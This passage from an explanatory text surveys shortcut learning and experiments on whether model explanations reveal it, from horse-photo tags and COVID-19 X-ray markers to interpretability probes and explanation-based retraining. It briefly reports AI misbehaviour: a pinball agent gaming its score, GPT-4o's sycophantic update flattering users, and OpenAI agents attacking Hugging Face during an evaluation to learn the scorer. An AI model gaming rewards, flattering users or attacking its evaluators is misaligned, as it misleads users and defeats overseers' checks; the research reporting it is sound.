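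The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. The neural network's map was bright over the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was bright over the lower left corner, where a tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in this widely used benchmark had such a tag, and the tags had gone unnoticed.

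They then checked this by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident but barely changed the neural network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are the closest thing to outside data in this case. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to miss horses in the real world. That may be too strong, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and the classifier must have used something else to recognize those.

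Some of that other evidence showed up when they looked at the whole data set. Reading heat maps one by one is slow, so they wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar maps. For horses it found four groups: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other surroundings typical of riding.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that had looked sound on horses. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had come to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye, but they missed the evidence there because they were not looking for blue borders.

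High scores in games can also come from shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played Atari pinball, a game in which such networks had outscored people. After long training, the flippers barely showed up in its heat maps. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, though a few such nudges would trigger the tilt mechanism on a physical machine.

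### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Positive X-rays were scarce, so developers often took them from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, a doctoral student who studied these systems, told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) that a system trained on such data can learn to recognise the data sets instead of the disease.

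DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way the earlier teams had. Their first data set had 408 positive films, collected from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative films from a single American hospital. For comparison, they built a second data set whose films all came from the Valencia region of Spain.

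The networks of DeGrave and colleagues had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out films from their own data set, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on films from the other, depending on which set they had trained on. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks had lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish data did no better than those trained on the American mixture, although the researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in films from one region.

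They considered other causes of the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network didn't explain it. They also checked whether the gap might exist because the positive films from journals showed obvious disease, while many of the Spanish patients had tested positive with clear lungs. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

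A test at other hospitals exposed the problem, and the explanations helped find the cause. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the films, the image edges and the shoulders. A second method used a generative network to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but often changed the markers and edges too.

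Then they swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative film. In the pair they show, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative film rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The predicted probability for the positive film was still about 99% with the other marker, so the network relied heavily on the marker but also used other information.

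DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest film, including films from elsewhere. If more men than women have the disease in both places, part of a network's score at both could come from recognising the patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues didn't measure how much their own networks gained this way, but they found that the networks used the patient's position in the frame, which differed between positive and negative films in both data sets. They conclude that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the original performance.

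There is little evidence that patients were harmed. According to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts*, several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for anything but research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts in the data rather than in a finished model. It used networks that each check for one kind of shortcut. If such a network can tell positive films from negative ones better than chance, the data contains that shortcut. The study found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative films in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither difference in three collections curated by medical professionals. More careful collection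 can therefore prevent some shortcuts before a model is trained, though the three curated collections may still contain others.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

The classifiers described so far learned from labelled examples. Many developers now start from a large model that someone else trained without labels for any particular task. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the developers train a small classifier on those numbers. A shortcut in the large model can carry over to every classifier built on it.

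In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested this with PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images. They used it to build a COVID-19 classifier from 2,597 negative films from the National Institutes of Health and 535 positive and negative films from the online collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier labelled all the institutes' films correctly, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 on 40% of the negative films from the online collection.

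The explanation method BiLRP takes two images that a model treats as similar and scores pairs of features, one from each image, by how much they add to the similarity. It showed that PubMedCLIP treated two COVID-19 X-rays as similar largely because both had writing on them. Testing the model separately on each of the two image sources would have exposed the 40% error rate more simply, but only to someone who knew which source each X-ray came from. BiLRP needed neither that information nor a diagnostic task.

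General-purpose models had related problems. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with text, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues pasted the logo onto every truck picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in fish pictures but hardly to the fish. On a rebalanced set in which every picture included a person, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for one and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the other. These losses are modest, so the classifiers must also have used relevant evidence.

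The drop was larger in factory inspection. Here the model sees only photographs of flawless products and gives each new photograph x an anomaly score:

f(x) = softmin_j ‖x − u_j‖²

The u_j are the flawless photographs, and softmin is a smooth version of the minimum, so the score is roughly the squared distance to the nearest flawless example. The detector labels a photograph defective if its score is above a threshold. It missed only 4% of defects. Heat maps showed that most of the score came from the defect, but some came from very fine detail in the background.

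To test this, Kauffmann and colleagues shrank the photographs with a better program, which smooths away fine detail. The share of missed defects rose to 26%. Fine detail had raised every score, so without it many defects no longer reached the threshold. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also got worse.

An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found such reasoning at least some of the time in every detector it examined. The detectors went wrong in different ways, and combining them reduced the problem.

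### When users reward the wrong thing

A model can also learn a wrong lesson from the people who use it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that OpenAI combines several reward signals in post-training, and that the April update introduced one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users may give a thumbs-up because an answer is correct or because it is agreeable.

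OpenAI's early assessment was that the update as a whole weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback probably made the flattery worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

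Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, with generally good results, and gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. A flattering model could be expected to do well on it, just as a classifier that reads the stamp does well on stamped films. None of the release tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

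Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem became clear within two days of the full release. No explanation method helped find it, so while the case is evidence against relying on scores, it doesn't show that explanations would have worked. OpenAI has since said it will test for flattery before each release and let doubts like the testers' block a launch. Researchers have also tried to repair preference training itself.

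*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined the written reasoning of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The reasoning suggested that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, a motive that a pass-or-fail score would not reveal. The Decoder's earlier *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had instead reported that they wanted to steal solutions. METR's finding is tentative because much of the reading was done by AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and because written reasoning may not match the process that produced an action.

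## Experiments on whether explanations reveal behaviour on new inputs

A researcher plants a shortcut in the training data by adding a feature that gives away the answer. She trains a model on this data, then checks that the model depends on the feature by adding it to clean images. She therefore knows what an explanation should show before she looks at it.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added one of three artifacts to images in a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, the hand X-ray model had to sort children into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty, and only pre-puberty X-rays carried the tag.

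They counted a model as spurious if its spurious score was above 0.85, which means that adding the artifact switched more than 85% of clean images to the artifact's class. A model counted as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every class. These cut-offs make the test easier than many real cases. The COVID-19 networks of DeGrave and colleagues, for example, used the side markers together with other evidence, so such networks could fall between the two groups.

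Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of gradient heat map, a ranking of training examples by influence, and TCAV, a concept method in which the user supplies example images of each concept. They made three comparisons:

- The known-signal measure takes a spurious model and an image with the artifact, and compares the explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the artifact. A high value is good.
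- The cause-for-concern measure takes clean images and compares a spurious model's explanations with a normal model's. A high value is bad, because someone who sees only clean images has nothing to notice.
- The false-alarm measure takes images with the artifact and again compares the two models. A high value is bad here too, because the explanation looks much the same whether or not the model uses the artifact.

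An index of visual resemblance measured how similar the heat maps were. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

On hand X-rays with the tag, the known-signal measure was between 0.65 and 0.81, so an engineer who suspects the tag and checks a tagged film will probably see it highlighted. But the maps also tend to highlight the tag when the model ignores it. The normal models' maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal tag-only map. For dogs, the plain gradient map was slightly more similar to the tag-only map for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71), so a highlighted tag in such a map is almost no evidence that the model uses the tag.

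Guided backpropagation, one of the four heat-map methods, scored highest on the known-signal measure and also gave the most false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type hardly depend on the network's upper layers. That might explain both results, since a map that mostly reflects the image will highlight any conspicuous tag.

On clean images, the other three methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42 on the cause-for-concern measure. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. The scores alone don't establish this, because weak similarity means the two models' maps did differ. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ. But in practice the engineer has only one model and nothing to compare its maps with.

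None of the heat maps revealed the blur, even when the experimenters knew about it. TCAV also had difficulty detecting the blur, but it detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts. When the user supplied only the joints and bones that a radiologist would examine, its scores did not differ detectably between spurious and normal models. Influence rankings could also reveal the tag, because the most influential training films for a tagged film were often tagged too, but only if someone thought to choose a tagged film.

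The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where the engineer doesn't suspect the shortcut and none of her images contain it. Nobody suspected the source tag in the PASCAL horse pictures either, but a fifth of the pictures had it, so heat maps could reveal it. An engineer who can look through the training data is therefore more likely to find a shortcut than this measure suggests, at least if it is one that people can see.

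### What people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A random half of the design warned them about possible spurious signals, and the other half left them blind. The median ratings were:

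| Explanation | Normal model, blind | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, blind | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned participants with concept scores rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for blind participants.

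The median ratings can be read slightly more favourably. All three explanations lowered the blind participants' rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the study reports these results as statistically significant. Influential examples also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they may just have made people warier. With heat maps and concept scores, the normal model kept its 4, so some participants may have noticed that something was wrong with the spurious one. Still, a middling 3 probably wouldn't stop a release. The medians are also noisy, since warned participants who saw no explanation rated the spurious model above the normal one.

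### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the three measures are hard to interpret. They built an ideal heat map, which highlights a planted stripe exactly when it should, and another made of pure noise. The ideal map scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure, and the noise map scored 0.996. The other two measures also barely separated the two maps.

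Their alternative replaces the human inspector with a second classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They generated explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained the classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

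The idea comes from information theory. With the best possible classifier, the average loss, measured in bits, would be

loss = 1 − D_JS,

where D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two collections of explanations. It is 0 if the collections have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Real classifiers usually fell too far short of the ideal for the formula to hold, which is why Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

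The experiments covered a heat-map method, influential examples and a concept method on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes. All three scored above 0.5 for every artifact. The heat maps scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one set and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other. On the second set, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with heat maps of clean images from classes unrelated to the artifact. People could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those maps.

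An ideal explanation shouldn't differ on images where the shortcut plays no part in the prediction. In Cardozo and colleagues' artificial example, their own ideal map scored only 0.49 on such images. The classifier has probably picked up a side effect of training on altered data rather than a reason shown in the map.

Cardozo and colleagues' experiment shows that explanations contain information about shortcuts that people miss, but an engineer couldn't use the method without clean comparison models. The classifier needs examples of explanations from both kinds of network, so someone has to know the artifact already and be able to train networks without it. An engineer who could do that could release one of the clean networks. Perhaps a classifier trained on many known artifacts would recognise an unfamiliar one, but the researchers trained a separate set of networks for each artifact and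 tested on the same artifact.

### Forecasting which rule a model will follow

Spotting a planted artifact is a limited test because the researcher checks for only one feature. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which general rule a model would follow on unfamiliar inputs, using only what they observed on familiar ones.

They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data:

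- Equal count: accept if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested: accept if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j, so that no parenthesis closes before one has opened.

Every training string satisfied both rules, as `(())` does, or neither, as `(()))` does. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of this kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings such as `)(`, which pass the equal-count rule but fail the nested one.

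Many models accepted nearly all of these strings and many others rejected most of them, a clear case of underspecification. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These models can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, an explanation could describe such a model perfectly on familiar strings and still omit the rule it uses on unfamiliar ones.

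Li and colleagues based their forecasts on attention heads, the components of a Transformer that determine how much information one position in a string takes from each of the others. They examined the weights that each head assigned from the end of the string. A position counts as a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened up to that point. Some heads gave all the violations higher weights than the other positions, or gave all of them lower weights. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

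Models that had a hierarchical head on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nested rule on new ones. This correlation held among two-layer models and among three-layer models separately, so it was not only due to deeper models having more such heads and following the nested rule more often. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nested rule.

A second experiment used 79 models that turned English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results on a sentence like "My unicorn that can swim will move the dogs", where the correct question starts with "Will" but the simpler first-auxiliary rule starts it with "Can". Attention heads that concentrated on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences again predicted which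 rule a model would use.

### When prediction and cause come apart

Li and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that the hierarchical heads carry out the nested rule. They ran an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a model to see what changes. They forced every head in a parenthesis model to give equal weight to all earlier positions, which erased any pattern in the weights.

Some hierarchical heads always put more weight on violations. In models where these heads were active on the new strings, the ablation made the models follow the nested rule less often, as expected if the heads help to apply it. A more common type, the sign-matching head, put more weight on violations only when the last position was a violation, and otherwise favoured the other positions. Sign-matching heads also predicted that a model would follow the nested rule, but the ablation made models with these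 heads follow it more often, so the heads had been interfering with the behaviour they predicted. In the question experiment, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

These results are compatible because the forecast uses a correlation across many models, while the ablation measures what one component does inside a model. A head can be a by-product of learning a rule without helping to apply it. Similarly, asthma predicted survival in the pneumonia records even though it didn't protect patients.

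This correlation might not hold if developers trained models differently. Li and colleagues observed it in small models that shared most of their design and training data. Someone who applies it to another model has to assume that it resembles the models they studied, which is the i.i.d. assumption applied to models instead of inputs.

Ablation results can also fail to carry over to new inputs. Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. So if disabling a component doesn't change a model's results on familiar data, an engineer can't conclude that the component is unimportant elsewhere.

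Anyone who knows the two rules can write a few strings like )( and test directly which one a model follows. Forecasts would be more useful where nobody can produce the new inputs beforehand, but the possible rules may also be unknown in those cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial, that they needed hundreds of models, and that single heads probably matter less in large models.

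### Flagging wrong answers from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had more success with causal evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict whether each of its answers to unfamiliar prompts was correct.

In one task, a language model must judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found that the model does this by comparing the price with each bound and combining the results. Huang and colleagues then made irrelevant changes, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

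Their best method, counterfactual simulation, first finds where the model stores an intermediate result, such as the outcome of a comparison. To do this, it searches for directions in the activations where copying the values from one prompt's run into another changes the answer as the known mechanism implies. It then copies the intermediate result from a new prompt's run into the runs of several familiar prompts. If those runs give the answer that the copied result implies, the model has probably handled the new prompt in its usual way, and its answer is probably right.

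In symbols, let V be the intermediate result, Y the answer, and B everything else in the activations. The method estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)],

which is the probability of the answer given the intermediate result, averaged over many backgrounds. If the answer depends on V as it should, changing the background makes little difference.

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to predict correctness from activations. They scored each method by its AUC in ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On the price task, the AUC of a probe at the end of the prompt fell from 0.955 on familiar prompts to 0.627 after the currency change, while that of counterfactual simulation fell from 0.907 to 0.856. On a task that involved identifying which of two people a sentence refers to, the probe's AUC fell from 0.822 to 0.607 when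 the names came from another language, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed above 0.99.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten shifted tests. It did less well on multiple-choice exam questions from mixed subjects, where it scored 0.785 on familiar questions, compared with 0.810 for the model's confidence. Researchers know little about any mechanism that such questions share. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so they don't show how many false alarms a user would get when errors are rare.

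Unlike a forecast such as that of Li and colleagues, counterfactual simulation needs the new prompts, though not their correct answers, so it could warn of failures during use but not predict them before release. It also assumes that the shift doesn't change the task. If users started to want something else, the model could apply its usual mechanism perfectly and be wrong every time without triggering a warning.

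Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them just as well before a wrong answer as before a right one.

### Concept dictionaries after a shift

Counterfactual simulation requires someone to have worked out the mechanism by hand. Researchers have tried to automate part of this work with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into candidate concepts. An autoencoder of this kind approximates an activation vector h as

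ĥ = Wz + b.

The columns of W are a dictionary of directions, often tens of thousands. The vector z gives the strength of each direction, and nearly all its entries are zero. Researchers give a direction a name, such as "legal language", based on the inputs that activate it. A transcoder is similar but reconstructs a layer's output from its input.

The dictionary comes from activations on familiar inputs, so it may fit badly after a shift. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure the misfit by comparing two sets of r directions: the ones in which the new activations are largest and the main ones in the dictionary. If Π_new and Π_dict are the projections onto the spaces they span, the faithfulness gap is

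Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖_F,

the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two matrices' entries. It is zero when the spaces coincide.

A two-dimensional example shows how a gap increases the loss. Suppose the dictionary has one main direction, and the mean squared activation after the shift is 9 along the new main direction and 1 at right angles to it. A dictionary aligned with the new main direction misses 1 of the total 10. If the shift has turned the main direction by 30 degrees, Δ is about 0.71 and the dictionary misses 3. Lim and colleagues prove that the extra loss always lies between two multiples of Δ².

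They also prove that, for a dictionary matched to the old activations, the gap can't exceed a multiple of the size of the shift. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a larger shift produces a larger gap. Their evidence for that is an experiment on a small two-layer network, where the gap and the reconstruction error grew steadily as they rotated and rescaled the inputs.

One experiment on language models tested how well a dictionary picks out directions that matter, by removing the top 32 and measuring how far the model's score for its output fell. The inputs were newer web text, financial filings and prompts designed to make models invent facts. Quickly adjusting the dictionary, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new setting, often helped. For a GPT-2 transcoder on the prompts designed to make models invent facts, the adjustment raised the measure from 0.737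 to 0.963. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the measure rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

The faithfulness gap alone is a poor guide to faithfulness. When Lim and colleagues only rotated the GPT-2 dictionary until the gap fell from 7.63 to 0, the removal measure worsened from 0.74 to 0.44. The full method left a gap of 1.59 but reached 0.96 on the removal measure. It also changes the directions in the dictionary while keeping the same activation strengths, so a name given to a direction before the adjustment may no longer be accurate.

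### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

An imperfect sparse autoencoder dictionary could still help people build detectors that work when the input distribution shifts. A linear probe can use every direction in the activations, including ones that reflect shortcuts, but a probe restricted to a few directions from the dictionary might be less able to use those.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on sparse autoencoders with ordinary logistic regression on the activations, using eight data sets whose test examples differed from the training examples. They translated some texts into other languages, and in others they altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression usually coped better with these changes. They also found that adding sparse autoencoders to a collection of standard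 methods gave no consistent improvement. The autoencoders could find spurious correlations in data, but so could simpler methods.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety task. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*, they trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) that did not occur in training. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders. The team gave basic research on the autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other projects had also failed to find good uses for them.

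The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues quickly find spurious correlations in their training data, which they then removed. They also trained the linear probes on the cleaned data, so the comparison may understate what the autoencoders contributed. But the team thought it could probably have found the same problems by other means, given more time.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment had tested. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not produce better probes, because a detector that depends on fewer concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier, without examining its direction. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the difference is still evidence against the autoencoders, since it suggests that they failed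 to find the right concepts.

Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding to choose which directions a probe may use. He and his collaborators did something similar with a classifier of biographies. They removed its known dependence on gender without needing data that separated gender from the intended answer. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which he took to mean that the task was easier than he had thought.

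## Experiments on training models by correcting their explanations

An engineer who discovers that a knee classifier relies on the stamp could collect films without stamps and retrain it, but that may take months. Explanatory interactive learning may offer a faster fix.

### The loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe the procedure for a learner that starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. On the knee films, each round would go like this:

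1. The program picks a film from the pool, usually one whose grade it is unsure of.
2. It predicts a grade and produces an explanation, such as a heat map.
3. The radiologist checks both and corrects what is wrong.
4. The program adds the film and her corrections to the training data and retrains the model.

If the grade and the reason are both right, the annotator corrects nothing. If the grade is wrong, she enters the right one, and Teso and Kersting don't ask her to comment on the explanation. If the grade is right but the reason is wrong, she marks the corner of the film as irrelevant. The rounds continue until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

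The overview by Teso and colleagues lists design principles for such systems, taken from work on the email sorter EluciDebug. Users should be able to reverse their changes easily, and the system should always act on feedback and show its effect. A radiologist who strikes out the stamp ten times and still sees it highlighted may stop correcting the model. According to the overview, no general method yet satisfies all the principles.

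Step 4 is the hard part because the model trains on films and grades, and "not the corner" is neither. Most methods either add a penalty to the training loss or add altered examples to the training data.

### A penalty on the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the person's objections into a mask A. The entry A_nd is 1 if pixel d of film n should not matter, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

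L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here y_nk is 1 if film n has grade k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network assigns to that grade.

- The "right answers" term is the usual loss for classifiers. It is small when the network gives the correct grades high probabilities, so a network that reads the stamp does well on it.
- The "right reasons" term takes the gradient of the log probabilities with respect to each pixel and keeps only the marked pixels. If slightly darkening the stamp would shift the probabilities, the loss goes up. Pixels over the joint have A_nd = 0 and add nothing.
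- The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small, which is a standard precaution against overfitting.

With only two grades, the middle term simplifies. Let p be the predicted probability of arthritis and s = log(p/(1 − p)). The gradient inside the brackets is (1 − 2p) ∂s/∂x, so the penalty is largest on films the network grades confidently and zero where p is 0.5.

Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients where gradients should be small, but don't require large ones over the joint. A network that predicts with high confidence can have small gradients even for relevant pixels, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

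Developers normally choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation score. That doesn't work here, because the validation films have the stamp too, so a network trained with no penalty would score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small did little harm, but with a much larger penalty the network did no better than chance.

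Their main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which their small network scored 96%. They added a grey square to a corner of every image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images, and test accuracy fell to 55%. When the squares were marked in A, accuracy returned to its level on the ordinary digits.

They also studied how many annotations the method needs, using small coloured images that satisfied both of two rules or neither. Without annotations, the networks always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Marking the corners as irrelevant made them learn the other rule instead, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some. Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant had a larger effect. The network then reached 95% accuracy with fewer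 than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without annotations. The theory of explanation constraints predicts such reductions when a constraint rules out most of the alternatives.

All of this requires someone who knows which inputs to mark. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of networks, each penalised for relying on the inputs that earlier ones were most sensitive to. An expert then picks the network with the most sensible explanations. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the ordinary accuracy, although some later ones relied on the squares again. An engineer could use this method without suspecting the stamp beforehand, because she would only have to recognise that the network relying on the joint is the better one.

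### Examples that contradict the shortcut

Teso and Kersting's algorithm, CAIPI, changes the data instead. It uses an explanation method called LIME, which removes parts of an input in many combinations, records how the model responds, and fits a linear formula with only a few non-zero weights to the responses. The parts with non-zero weights are the explanation.

The user returns the set C of parts that the explanation wrongly marks as relevant. For each part in C, the program makes c copies of the example with that part changed and the label kept, which gives c × |C| new training examples. It can fill the part with random values, use some alternative value, or copy the same part from another example of the same class. The last option would work badly for the stamp, because other arthritic films usually have a stamp in the corner too.

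The hospitals described earlier illustrate the effect. There, the signs in the joint match the label on 90% of the training films, and the stamp matches it on 95%. Suppose the program makes one copy of every film and adds or removes the stamp at random. Across originals and copies, the stamp then matches the label on only 72.5% of films, while the joint still matches on 90%. The most accurate rule therefore follows the joint whenever the two clues disagree. Copying slightly more than one film in eight, chosen at random, would be enough to make the joint the more accurate clue. This assumes that the network can't distinguish edited films from originals, for example by traces that the editing leaves in the corner.

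Teso and Kersting tested the added examples on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, using the same kind of grey squares. Without corrections, a simple network was right on 48% of the test pictures. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three or more raised it to about 85%, roughly what the gradient penalty achieved.

This experiment didn't use the loop, because the program corrected every training picture at once. So it shows that the network can learn from such corrections, but not how many a user would have to make. In practice, a user might say once that the squares don't matter and let a program make the copies.

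Whether corrections work also depends on the model. Teso and Kersting tested two versions of a linear classifier in the full loop, using the coloured images of Ross and colleagues. One version favoured rules with few non-zero weights, and the corrections steered it to whichever rule the simulated user treated as correct. The other favoured many small weights. It could fit the examples with a mixture of both rules, and the corrections had little effect on it.

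### Diseased leaves and photographs of horses

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the gradient penalty to networks that had to tell healthy sugar-beet leaves from leaves infected with *Cercospora*, a fungus that causes leaf spots. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. On hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph, a network averaged 99% accuracy across the two classes, which seemed suspiciously high for such a hard task. Heat maps showed that the network was using the agar, the gel that the pieces of leaf lay on.

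The researchers marked the background as irrelevant and retrained. They then tested both networks on images in which a uniform filling replaced the background:

| Test images | Uncorrected network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background filled with the average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background filled with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

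Guessing between two classes would give 50%. The correction lowered accuracy by four points on the original images and raised it by either six or 32 points on the altered ones, depending on the filling. The direction of the effect is therefore clearer than its size. On ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, the penalty lowered accuracy from 89% to 87% and did not completely stop the network from using the background.

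The correction suited the task because an expert can say with confidence that the disease is not in the gel, even though she can't say which part of an early infected leaf should count as evidence. Similarly, a radiologist may be unsure about a faint bone texture but certain that the stamp on an image is not a sign of disease.

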